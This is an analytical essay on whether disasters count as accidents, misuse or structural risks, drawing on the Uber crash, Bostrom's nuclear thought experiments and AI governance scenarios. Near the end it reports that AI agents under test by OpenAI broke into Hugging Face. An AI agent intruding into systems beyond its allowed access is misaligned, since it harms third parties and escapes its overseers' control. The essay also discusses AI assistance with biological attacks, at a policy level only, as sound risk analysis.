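On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show how an apparent accident can have structural causes. Commentators first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough to stop, but that engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake.

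The engineers feared that an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors'. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but these career and market pressures would have remained. Uber said it had disabled automatic emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018).

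Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in February 2019, nine months before the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reached its conclusions. Those conclusions complicate their account. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Insurance Journal reported that the software determined that hard braking was needed only 1.3 seconds before impact.

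At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds and about 26 metres in 1.3 seconds. A hard stop from that speed on a dry road takes very roughly 25 to 30 metres. Emergency braking at the last moment would have slowed the car considerably but might not have stopped it in time. If the software had correctly identified what was ahead, the car would have had plenty of room to stop. The commentators who blamed the vision system seem to have been partly right.

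The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road. She was supposed to take over in an emergency, but her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works), all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were that Herzberg was impaired and crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee testing. The board's chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, as quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

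The findings suggest several counterfactuals. The effects in this table are rough judgements, not NTSB findings.

| Supposed change | Effect on this crash | Effect on the risk of similar crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The operator watches the road | Probably prevents it | Small, since other operators also lose concentration |
| The engineers leave emergency braking on | Makes it less severe, and may prevent it | Moderate at Uber |
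| The software recognizes a person pushing a bicycle | Probably prevents it | Large for this particular failure |
| Uber's managers give safety more weight | Probably prevents it | Large at Uber, small at other companies |
| Arizona examines safety plans before allowing tests | May prevent it | Potentially large for every company testing there |

Whether the crash counts as structural depends on whether one asks about the level of risk or the particular harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether changing one agent would leave the level of risk unchanged. Most of the risk would have remained with a more attentive operator, so on their view the structural causes matter a lot. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines structural risks as harms that changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented. The operator probably would have prevented the crash by looking up from her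 phone, so it isn't structural on that definition, despite the pressures on Uber.

The crash also tests the claim that "accident" assumes enforcement. According to Insurance Journal, the federal road safety regulator neither tested nor certified self-driving cars before companies put them on public roads. Prosecutors in Arizona decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Enforcement was very weak for a rich country, yet people still readily called the crash an accident.

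The NTSB recommended that the federal regulator require companies to submit safety assessments and evaluate them, and that Arizona have a group of experts examine applications before granting permits. It also recommended that Uber finish introducing a safety management system. A company can adopt such a system by itself, but the other recommendations need public bodies with enough staff and knowledge to judge what companies send them, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe say regulators tend to lack these.

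### A perspective or a category

People soon began to use the idea of structural risk in different ways. Some asked what proportion of the existential risk from AI was structural, as if each risk had to be classed as accident, misuse or structural. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, reply that structure is "first and foremost" a perspective, which involves looking for incentives that make people, even competent and well-intentioned ones, more likely to do something harmful. One can look for such incentives behind any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what share of risks is structural, and more sense to ask how important structural causes are for a given risk, or how much changing people's incentives would reduce it.

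Clarke and Whittlestone find it useful to separate two groups of risks. In the first, incentives affect how people build or use AI, as at Uber. In the second, AI contributes to a harm that need not directly involve it, such as a nuclear war made more likely because AI has exposed previously secure missiles. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse. If researchers publish a language model to improve their reputations and somebody uses it to mass-produce misinformation, the case involves both bad incentives and malice. But if competent companies with no ill intent gradually hand control to AI systems to stay in business, Clarke and Whittlestone count that as neither an accident nor misuse.

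Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks into those with prior structural causes, those with prior causes in AI systems, and harmful feedback loops. These categories are interrelated, so a risk could presumably move between them as a feedback loop developed. He recommends institutional resilience and adaptive governance, which suggests that the structural approach treats good institutions as something people still have to build.

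Whether structure is treated as a perspective or a category affects how risks are classified when governance improves. Suppose Arizona had introduced strict permits in 2017 and companies no longer gained by cutting corners on safety. Someone using structure as a perspective would then attribute less of the remaining crash risk to incentives and more to engineering faults, without having to relabel any risk. If each risk is instead classified by its main cause, the same reform could turn a structural risk into an accident risk, perhaps immediately. Clarke and Whittlestone allow structural risk to be defined as a category in this way but warn that its boundaries would be vague.

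### Whether "accident" hides negligence

A different objection is that the word "accident" understates people's responsibility. Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk) that it makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable when the developers should have known better, and some of them almost certainly did. He also objects to "misuse", because it suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world, and practically nobody wants that. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

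Krueger is unusually open about his governance baseline. He expects that, "absent regulation", reckless and negligent deployment will be the default for any technology that could do great harm to outsiders. Good regulation would presumably weaken his objection somewhat, because a larger share of the remaining disasters would be ones that careful people had failed to foresee.

Krueger made a similar complaint to Clarke about the Uber crash, which Clarke and Whittlestone had said could also be "well-described" as an accident risk. Krueger found it hard to imagine that the engineers didn't realize that disabling the brake would probably make the cars less safe. Clarke largely agreed and said he would no longer use "well-described". He had also come to doubt that the categories were worth having. He wrote that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a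 complicated mixture of all three. Each risk could be named after the cause it "mostly" has, but he thought it was unclear what "mostly" means. His own *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* sorts risks by how they lead to catastrophe, for example through power-seeking AI systems or through AI-enabled totalitarianism, and doesn't use the three labels.

Rohin Shah, later the lead author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, replied that calling a product failure an "accident" seems to invite blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. "Structural" sounded much more like an excuse to him, because it suggests that no particular person or organization was at fault. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that going back to "accident" would make people think developers just needed to be more careful and overlook the incentives to be less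 careful.

Other commenters offered evidence on both sides. Olivier Coutu pointed out that road safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident", and his understanding was that they object to its suggestion that nobody should be blamed. Steven Byrnes replied that the US presidential commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station assigned plenty of blame. Rob Bensinger thought that replacing the word with "recklessness" could backfire, because researchers who don't feel reckless would conclude that the warning wasn't about them. English speakers evidently differ over what "accident" implies. Krueger later clarified that he mainly objects to treating accident and misuse as a dichotomy.

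Research on past disasters gives him some support. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people knew beforehand about the hazards behind catastrophes such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, but failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons. The paper calls the idea that these were freak accidents a common misconception. Its account of the 737 MAX also shows that having a regulator may not be enough. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities around a new subsystem. It told regulators that the subsystem's performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the subsystem worked differently in important ways in the new aircraft.

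But a known hazard doesn't always mean that somebody was negligent. Kroll and colleagues also advise investigators to generally assume that the people running a system acted in good faith on the information they had. In a large organization, one team may know about a fault while the people who could act on it don't. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* similarly describes drift towards failure without negligence or malice. Calling such cases negligence may blame people who did nothing unreasonable, though "accident" may understate how predictable the harm was.

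The law has a finer scale, which a commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post set out. It runs from full intent down to oblique intent, where someone knows that the harm will be a side effect; recklessness, where they know there is a chance of it; negligence, where they should have known; and accident, where nobody could have expected them to know. On this scale, Uber's engineers were reckless if they realized that turning off the brake might kill somebody, and negligent if they didn't realize it but should have.

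Unlike "unintended", the lower end of the scale depends on institutions, because in practice courts, regulators and professional bodies decide what an engineer should have known. If Arizona had required test cars to keep emergency braking switched on, Uber could hardly have claimed that it had no reason to think the brake important. Without such a rule, its lawyers could argue this more easily. Shah and Byrnes would call the crash an accident either way, because nobody wanted it to happen. But if "accident" means harm without negligence, a new safety standard could change which crashes count as accidents.

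## Bostrom's test for telling an accident from a coordination failure

People sometimes cause a disaster that none of them wanted, because each was afraid of what a rival would do first. Calling such a disaster an accident is fair, but it leaves out the rivalry. Bostrom faced this problem when he defined Type-0, his category for technologies with a hidden danger, and he addressed it by imagining a different history of the atomic bomb.

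### Castle Bravissimo

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, working on the American bomb project, realized that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. He worried that it could start a thermonuclear reaction that would spread through the air or the oceans. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior, Arthur Compton, and ordered more calculations. These indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first nuclear test, Trinity, confirmed it in July 1945. However, the physicists wrote in their report on the question that further work was "highly desirable", because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

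In 1954 American scientists got a different calculation badly wrong. The fuel for Castle Bravo, a test of an early thermonuclear bomb, contained two isotopes of lithium. The scientists assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the reaction and predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. But lithium-7 contributed even more, and the bomb released 15 megatons. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and the fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

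Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the scientists made their mistake about Castle Bravo and not about Trinity. If a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and this had been as easy to overlook as the contribution of lithium-7, life on land would have ended in 1945. He calls this scenario "Castle Bravissimo".

Bostrom changes one detail of this case, which otherwise looks like a perfect example of Type-0. He supposes that careful calculations had put the chance of ignition at 1 per cent, and that proving whether the true chance was zero or one would have taken another ten years of study. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everybody to wait those ten years. (Bostrom adds in a note, "And if 10 years, why not permanently.") But they would also have feared that Germany had an advanced bomb project and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk of destroying the world,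 so they might have run the test anyway to make a Nazi nuclear monopoly less likely.

If the atmosphere had then ignited, nobody would have intended it, but Bostrom says this version still fits Type-2a, in which powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. The usual example of Type-2a is a deliberate attack. In this version, the actors instead have an incentive to take a gamble that puts the whole world at risk.

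### The coordination test

Bostrom therefore requires that a Type-0 disaster come from "bad luck, not coordination failure", meaning that the key actors would have gone ahead even with adequate coordination because they mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the harms. Applying this test means imagining the same people, with the same understanding of physics, but able to make agreements and rely on one another to keep them.

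With a known risk of 1 per cent, they would presumably have agreed to wait, so the disaster was a coordination failure. If nobody had noticed the risk, they would have had no reason to agree to wait, which makes the disaster look like bad luck. Bostrom calls even the original scenario ambiguous, because it is unclear how much to blame miscalculation and how much to blame a lack of coordination. Scientists racing a wartime enemy presumably have less time to look for mistakes.

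Some evidence suggests that the real project would have stopped at a 1 per cent chance of ignition. Nautilus describes a 1959 article by the writer Pearl Buck, which reported that Compton decided to continue only if the chance was below three in a million. One per cent is over 3,000 times higher. *Forestalling atmospheric ignition* quotes him as saying that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. If he meant it and the government listened, the Americans would have held back without any agreement with Germany. But both accounts rely on what Buck reported many years later, and Compton was not the only person with a say.

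The fear of Germany may have been exaggerated too. A uranium bomb that relied on slow neutrons would have fizzled, and the evidence suggests that the German programme never considered using fast ones (Ord 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Bostrom mentions an account by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, which suggests that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler and that this may have made Hitler less enthusiastic about the bomb. Better intelligence might therefore have removed the Americans' reason to gamble.

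Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test, and the scientists carried on. Fear of a German bomb can help explain why the United States built the bomb, but not why it tested one that July. Anyone applying the coordination test has to choose which of these decisions to examine.

Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could create a real version of the 1 per cent scenario. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. The analogy is common in arguments about AI, and *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* reviews the nuclear history behind one recent use of it.

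Bostrom concedes in a note that coordination problems may play a small part even in the strange-matter experiment, his clearest case of Type-0. The officials who fund particle accelerators may care more about scientific curiosity, and less about safety, than the public that pays for them. Countries may also compete for prestige.

### Adding questions about care and policing

The coordination test doesn't show whether more scrutiny would have prevented a disaster. It is also of little use for an attack by one person, whose plans don't depend on what others have agreed to.

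One way to extend the test is to keep the event fixed, start from the governance that existed at the time, and ask whether each of these changes would have prevented it:

- More care: the developer checks more thoroughly or accepts less risk, and nobody else changes.
- Better policing: the state is better able to stop individuals and small groups before they act.
- Better coordination: the people or states whose decisions matter can reach an agreement and rely on one another to keep it.

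This report introduces the extension, which Bostrom doesn't propose. The question about care is close to the change that Zwetsloot and Dafoe associate with accidents. But the question about policing concerns the institution that might stop a malicious person, whereas they imagine changing the person's motives or access.

The answers below are rough judgements about two real or imagined nuclear tests and three of Bostrom's other scenarios.

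| Event | More care by the developer | Better policing | Better coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo releases 15 megatons | Probably prevents it | No effect | Prevents it, if the superpowers ban such tests |
| A test ignites the atmosphere despite a known 1 per cent risk | Prevents this test, though another country may run one | No effect | Prevents it |
| An experiment converts the planet into strange matter | Prevents it only if the extra checks reveal the danger | No effect | Probably little effect |
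| Someone destroys a city with a homemade nuclear bomb | Delays it at best, since others would rediscover the method | Prevents it | Not enough without better policing |
| Someone releases a pathogen in a state that is neither able nor willing to monitor its citizens | Delays it at best | Not enough, since the state would not use its new powers | Not enough, since the state could not do what it had promised |

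What Bostrom calls bad luck includes both disasters that more care could have prevented and disasters that it could not. The scientists behind Castle Bravo could presumably have learned more about lithium-7 before they detonated a multi-megaton bomb containing it. But if a danger depended on physics that nobody would understand for another century, no realistic amount of checking would have revealed it. Both cases could pass the coordination test, but only the second is purely bad luck. Krueger, who objects to calling negligent disasters accidents, would presumably want to distinguish the two.

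Bostrom thinks that even where more care would have prevented a disaster, appeals for voluntary restraint may have little effect on risk-takers who gain profit or prestige for themselves while everyone else shares the danger. He thinks the solution may require stronger global governance. So the developer's carelessness can have a structural cause.

The size of the imagined change also matters. Slightly better policing might catch an attacker who boasts about his plans online, but catching one who tells nobody would take something close to total surveillance. The most informative answer is therefore the smallest change that would have been enough to stop the attack.

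### What "adequately coordinated" could mean

Bostrom never specifies how much coordination is adequate. In the 1 per cent scenario, the United States and Germany are at war. If their governments had been able to make and keep a pact about nuclear weapons, they might also have been able to avoid the war, and then perhaps nobody would have rushed to build a bomb. A useful answer requires imagining a narrower kind of coordination, such as a ban on nuclear tests that both sides could verify while the war continued. That would be a strange arrangement, but it at least isolates the decision to test the bomb.

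The people who need to coordinate may be scientists rather than governments. Ord describes how Leo Szilard, who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, tried to persuade other physicists to keep quiet about it. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and his team published anyway in the spring of 1939. By the end of April, German officials had held a secret meeting on fission, and a secret project followed immediately. An agreement among a handful of physicists might have delayed the race for an atomic bomb, although Ord thinks the idea of a chain reaction was very easy to discover once people knew about fission.

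Coordination could also include pooling judgments. Bostrom describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which people with the same goals judge the evidence differently and the most optimistic of them acts. Suppose five laboratories can each run a dangerous experiment, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If each decides for itself, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. If they take a majority vote and all abide by it, the chance is about 6 per cent. The laboratories aren't competing, so a promise not to race wouldn't help. Whether the resulting disaster is a coordination failure depends on whether "adequately coordinated" laboratories would have voted.

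People who coordinate perfectly may also accept a large risk because they want the benefit that could follow. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching gives people longer lives on average as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent.

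Suppose, as in Castle Bravissimo, that the superintelligence has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone and that ten years of research would remove the risk. If people have an average of 40 years left and a constant death rate, about 22 per cent of them would die during those ten years. Coordinated actors who cared only about existing people's life expectancy would launch at once, and if everybody died, the disaster would look more like Type-0 than Type-2a. If they also cared about all the people who might live in the future, they would probably wait, because the loss from a ten-year delay is very small compared with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything. A disaster caused by launching early would then be a coordination failure. So the category can depend on the actors' values even when the technology, the risk and the quality of coordination are the same.

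Opinions about the right values differ widely. In a comment on the version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* posted for online discussion, Bostrom writes that he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people is the correct stance, though it might be part of a more plausible view. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even higher risks. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and finds that position abhorrent under present circumstances.

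The result in the 1 per cent nuclear scenario depends much less on who is coordinating, what they know and what they value. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone is equivalent to 23 million expected deaths. The main benefit of accepting that risk was getting ahead of a rival, and a reliable agreement would have removed that benefit. The countries would therefore have waited under almost any reasonable meaning of "adequately coordinated". The test is least reliable when a technology offers large benefits even without a race, and anyone who applies it to such a technology should state their assumptions about all three.

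### Changes that work alone, and changes that work only together

More careful study of lithium-7 would have prevented the Castle Bravo disaster, and so would an agreement between the superpowers not to test thermonuclear bombs. It would therefore be arbitrary to call the disaster a coordination failure just because a treaty would have prevented it. Lawyers have a similar difficulty assigning cause when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.

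The pathogen attack in the table creates the opposite difficulty. Better policing and better coordination together could have prevented it, because the state would then have been able and obliged to watch for attackers, but neither would have been enough alone. Someone who considered each separately would therefore wrongly conclude that governance made no difference and that the attack was bad luck.

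The solution is to consider the three changes in combination. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight possibilities, including no change at all. The test is to find the smallest combinations that would have prevented the event. Castle Bravo has two, since either more care or better coordination would have been enough on its own. The pathogen case has only one, better policing together with better coordination.

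Ord uses the same logic in a diagram of what a country needed to build an atomic bomb. The country had to understand fission and chain reactions and make a major political commitment, but it could use either uranium or plutonium. Others could hinder the project by removing something both routes needed or by blocking each route separately.

This makes the extended test more accurate, but some events no longer have a single category. An analyst who needs one could classify the event by the cheapest or least intrusive change that would have worked. That would be a judgement about policy, and an analyst with a different budget could reasonably choose a different change.

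### What remains under ideal governance

If an analyst takes ideal coordination as the baseline instead of using it only for comparison, nobody runs a dangerous test for fear of a rival, so there are no coordination failures to find. Structural risk then seems to disappear, and every remaining disaster caused by well-meaning people is bad luck. One might suspect that the category of structural risk was never about the technology and was only a way to criticize governments.

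But misuse would become just as rare in a world with perfect preventive policing, and people still classify a poisoning as misuse rather than as a policing failure. A category can describe much of what happens in the actual world even if it would be empty in an ideal one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of the European railways before the First World War. On one interpretation, which historians dispute, the railways' interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war. Better diplomacy might have prevented the war, but on that interpretation the railways are still part of why it happened.

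Even ideal coordination would leave causes of failure other than bad luck. The five laboratories in the earlier example could agree to vote and still reach the wrong answer because all of them had checked their work badly. Coordinated actors might also fully understand a risk, accept it for the sake of the benefits, and lose. Bostrom's definition fits this last case slightly awkwardly, because it requires the actors to be wrong in believing that the benefits outweigh the costs, and a sensible gamble can still turn out badly.

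Ideal governance may be useful as a comparison, but it is therefore a poor baseline for classifying the risks people actually face. An analyst who used it would attribute nearly all of those risks to ignorance or luck and overlook the incentives that a treaty or a regulator could change.

### Whether governance can change a category at all

A more basic challenge is that the categories describe what people did and intended, and imagining better institutions changes neither. A woman who poisons a reservoir has misused a chemical, however good or bad the police are. The scientists in Castle Bravissimo caused an accident whether or not Germany had a bomb project, because none of them wanted to burn the atmosphere. Better governance would have made both events less likely and suggested different remedies, but on this view a different baseline would not change their categories.

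There are good practical reasons for this view. Suppose a country stops investigating poisonings, so its analysts reclassify them from "misuse" to "structural failure". Official figures would show misuse falling while more people were being poisoned, and nobody could compare that country with its neighbours. The new label would also direct attention away from the poisoners. Intentions are usually easier to establish than counterfactuals, because a court can examine messages and question witnesses, but nobody can find out what Hitler would have agreed to. Even Bostrom's vulnerability types partly support the objection, since a Type-1 technology remains Type-1 however good the police become.

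The objection is correct about categories that depend on intent. If misuse means deliberately causing harm with a technology, and an accident is harm that nobody intended, a new treaty or a larger police force doesn't change which of the two a given harm is.

But some categories depend on what would have prevented the harm. Medicine uses both kinds. A death from measles can be described that way in any country and any century, but it counts as vaccine-preventable only once there is a vaccine. Doctors need the first description to diagnose patients and the second to decide what a health service should have done. People accept the second as legitimate even though it changed when the vaccine arrived.

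Structural risk is in the second group, because Zwetsloot and Dafoe characterize it by what happens when one agent behaves differently. Suppose several governments are racing to test a bomb that has a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere. If one of them stops, the others will probably go ahead, so most of the risk remains and it is structural. Suppose instead that a treaty has ended every bomb programme except one, and the last government still plans to run the test for prestige. If that government changes its mind, nearly all the risk disappears, so the risk is not structural, even though the bomb, the physics and the lack of any intention to destroy the world are the same as in the first case.

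Bostrom's own categories don't change in this example. The technology remains a Type-2a vulnerability after the treaty, because powerful actors would still have an incentive to gamble with it in the default condition. His coordination test also assumes a fixed level of coordination, regardless of the actual level. A category that depends on prevention therefore changes with governance only if its definition uses actual conditions in the rest of the world.

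Much of the disagreement may come from lists that mix the two kinds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for example, defines misuse by intent but structural risk by prevention. A reader who learns that misuse stays misuse under any government could easily assume the same of structural risk. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks based on accountability, avoids some of this confusion by separating whether the people responsible acted deliberately from whether they were unified.

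The two descriptions can be used together, since a disaster can be both unintended and structural. An analyst could record the intent once and attach a date to the judgement about whether the disaster could have been prevented. This would keep the statistics on poisonings comparable while still showing when a country had lost the ability to prevent them.

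## Three AI risks reclassified under different governance

As with a nuclear test, an analyst can ask whether more care, better policing or better coordination would prevent the harm from an AI risk. The table below applies this question to three cases. In the first, a person wants AI help with a biological attack. In the second, a developer releases a system it thinks is unsafe because a rival would otherwise take the lead. The third is a real event from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The biological attack has two rows because the answer depends heavily on whether the attacker uses a model on its provider's computers or one they have downloaded.

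Under "effective policing and regulation", the country where the danger arises has capable police and regulators but cannot bind other countries. Under "strong global governance", states can hold one another and their large companies to agreements, but they watch individuals no more closely than they do today. The default condition has neither strength. The entries are judgements, and some could reasonably have been decided differently.

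| Case | Effective policing and regulation | Semi-anarchic default condition | Strong global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack, hosted model | Misuse. Type-1 if easy and deadly enough. Remedy: providers must check users and report plots. | Misuse, partly structural. Type-1 if easy and deadly enough. Remedy: providers close accounts and warn one another. | Misuse. Type-1 if easy and deadly enough. Remedy: every country holds its providers to the same checks. |
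| Biological attack, open weights | Misuse. Type-1 if easy and deadly enough. Remedy: DNA suppliers screen orders and police intercept attackers. | Misuse and structural. Type-1 if easy and deadly enough. Remedy: developers withhold dangerous weights, and suppliers screen voluntarily. | Misuse, and still structural once the weights are out. Type-1 if easy and deadly enough. Remedy: states ban dangerous releases in advance. |
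| Unsafe release in a race | Accident, and also structural if the rival is abroad. Type-2a if the system could devastate civilization. Remedy: a regulator must approve releases. | Accident and structural. Type-2a if the system could devastate civilization. Remedy: the rivals negotiate limits that each can verify. | Accident. Type-2a if the system could devastate civilization. Remedy: states enforce a shared limit. |
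| Hugging Face intrusion | Accident, and negligence if OpenAI broke a testing rule. No type. Remedy: a regulator sets and inspects containment rules. | Accident, arguably negligent, perhaps partly structural. No type. Remedy: companies monitor tests and stop them early. | Accident. No type. Remedy: countries agree on common testing rules and share incident reports. |

Bostrom's type stays the same across each row because he defines the types by what would happen in the default condition. The intrusion did far too little harm to qualify for a type under any governance.

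The labels "misuse" and "accident" also stay the same across each row because they depend on what people intended. The entries that change are the remedies, whether the risk is also structural, and whether "negligence" is a fair description.

### An attacker whose account the provider can close

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so an attacker has to send requests to a company that can refuse them, close the account and call the police. Bostrom recommends a similar arrangement for DNA, in which a few closely monitored companies could offer synthesis as a service instead of anybody being allowed to buy a synthesis machine.

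More care by one provider prevents the attack only if the attacker has nowhere else to go. Suppose that four companies offer equally capable models, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of noticing what he wants and turning him away. If he tries them one after another, he has a 34 per cent chance of getting help from at least one. If one company makes its checks perfect, the chance falls only to 27 per cent. But if the first company to catch him has to warn the rest, and they all refuse him, it falls to 10 per cent. (The example assumes that the companies' mistakes are independent. A request that looks innocent to one company may well look innocent to all of them, in which case trying several helps him less.)

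The table calls the risk partly structural in the default condition because a single company's caution achieves fairly little, and the company may lose customers if its checks are strict. A regulator can remove most of that problem by imposing the same duties on every provider in the country. The attacker might then turn to a provider abroad, and global governance would help in that case.

### An attacker who has downloaded the model

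When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can run the model. The developer can then no longer see users' requests, close their accounts or recall the copies. Being more careful helps only before the release, and only if nobody else publishes a comparable model.

Other people can still intervene. A DNA supplier can refuse an order, a laboratory manager can ask what a visitor is doing, and a relative can call the police. In a country with effective policing and regulation, these checks might be enough, so "misuse" describes most of the problem. In the default condition, a supplier who refuses may only send the attacker to a less careful one. Even if somebody stops him, everyone else with his motives still has the model. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural questions is whether a technology produces "dual-use capabilities that could easily diffuse",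 meaning abilities with both good and harmful uses that could easily spread. Openly released weights are a very clear example.

The effect of strong global governance depends on whether it is in place before the release. States could agree beforehand that no developer may publish weights above some level of danger, which would mostly remove the structural part of the risk. After the release, the same agreement would not affect the weights already published. States could still agree on rules for DNA suppliers, but the remaining danger comes from individuals whom the police cannot watch. Stopping nearly all of them would take much better policing and a way to make reluctant states adopt it.

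Whether either version is a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy the attack is and how many people it could kill. Bostrom compares two projects that each take five semi-skilled people a year. If the project produces one bulky nuclear device of a few kilotons, the world might not have a Type-1 vulnerability, because most cities would probably survive. If it produces a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, the world would have one, because only one group has to succeed. AI could therefore create a Type-1 vulnerability without making an attack easy for a typical beginner.

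### A trial of AI help for novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much language models help beginners with real laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the web. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

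The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each task. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or helped them a lot. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

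The trial's headline result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested models from mid-2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate.

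Other features make the trial hard to compare with an attack. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials, which would have made their work easier than an attacker's. They also performed each step as a separate exercise. The models' safety classifiers (programs that detect and block dangerous requests) were switched off, so the trial provides little evidence of how well a provider's checks work. In that respect the participants were closer to someone who has downloaded a model than to an ordinary customer.

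The results affect the choice of remedy. If AI adds little to what a person can learn from the web, closing their account prevents little, and the effort would be better directed at laboratories and DNA suppliers. If AI more than doubles their chances, which the trial cannot rule out even for the older models, the AI provider's checks matter much more.

### A developer that fears its rival

Suppose a developer thinks its new system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Its only rival is less careful, and the rival's system would have a 20 per cent chance. The developer thinks that if it holds back, there is a 90 per cent chance the rival will release its system. For simplicity, assume only one of the two systems is ever released.

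If the developer releases, the risk is 10 per cent. If it holds back, the risk is 90 per cent of 20 per cent, or 18 per cent. The risk is structural and particularly hard to reduce, because more care by this one developer makes the world less safe. The catastrophe would also be an accident, in that nobody wanted it, though it would probably count as reckless in law. Bostrom classifies a race like this as Type-2a if the system could devastate civilization. Better policing of individuals would not reduce the risk.

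A regulator that governs both companies can stop both from releasing, which removes nearly all the risk. If one releases anyway, the risk comes mainly from that company's decision and is no longer structural. If the rival is abroad, the regulator can stop only the company at home, and on these numbers the same ban would raise the risk from 10 to 18 per cent.

Under strong global governance, the rival might have only a 5 per cent chance of breaking an agreement. The risk would then be 1 per cent if the developer holds back. The developer's own decision would account for most of the danger, so a release would no longer count as a structural risk. Bostrom lists regulating development races among the things global governance would have to be able to do.

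All of this depends on the developer's opinion of its rival, which is convenient for a company that wants to release. With these levels of risk, holding back is safer if the rival is less than 50 per cent likely to go ahead. Two companies might each believe that the other is twice as dangerous, and each might release in the sincere belief that it was protecting the world, but at least one of them would be wrong. An analyst should ask what the rival would actually have done, as well as what the developer feared. If the rival would have waited, the release was a misjudgement or an excuse, and an accurate report about the rival might have prevented it.

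Companies sometimes hold back without an agreement. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI said the work on safeguards came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company and state attorneys general were asking questions, so the pause is only weak evidence of what a developer would do if nothing had visibly gone wrong.

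### What happened at Hugging Face

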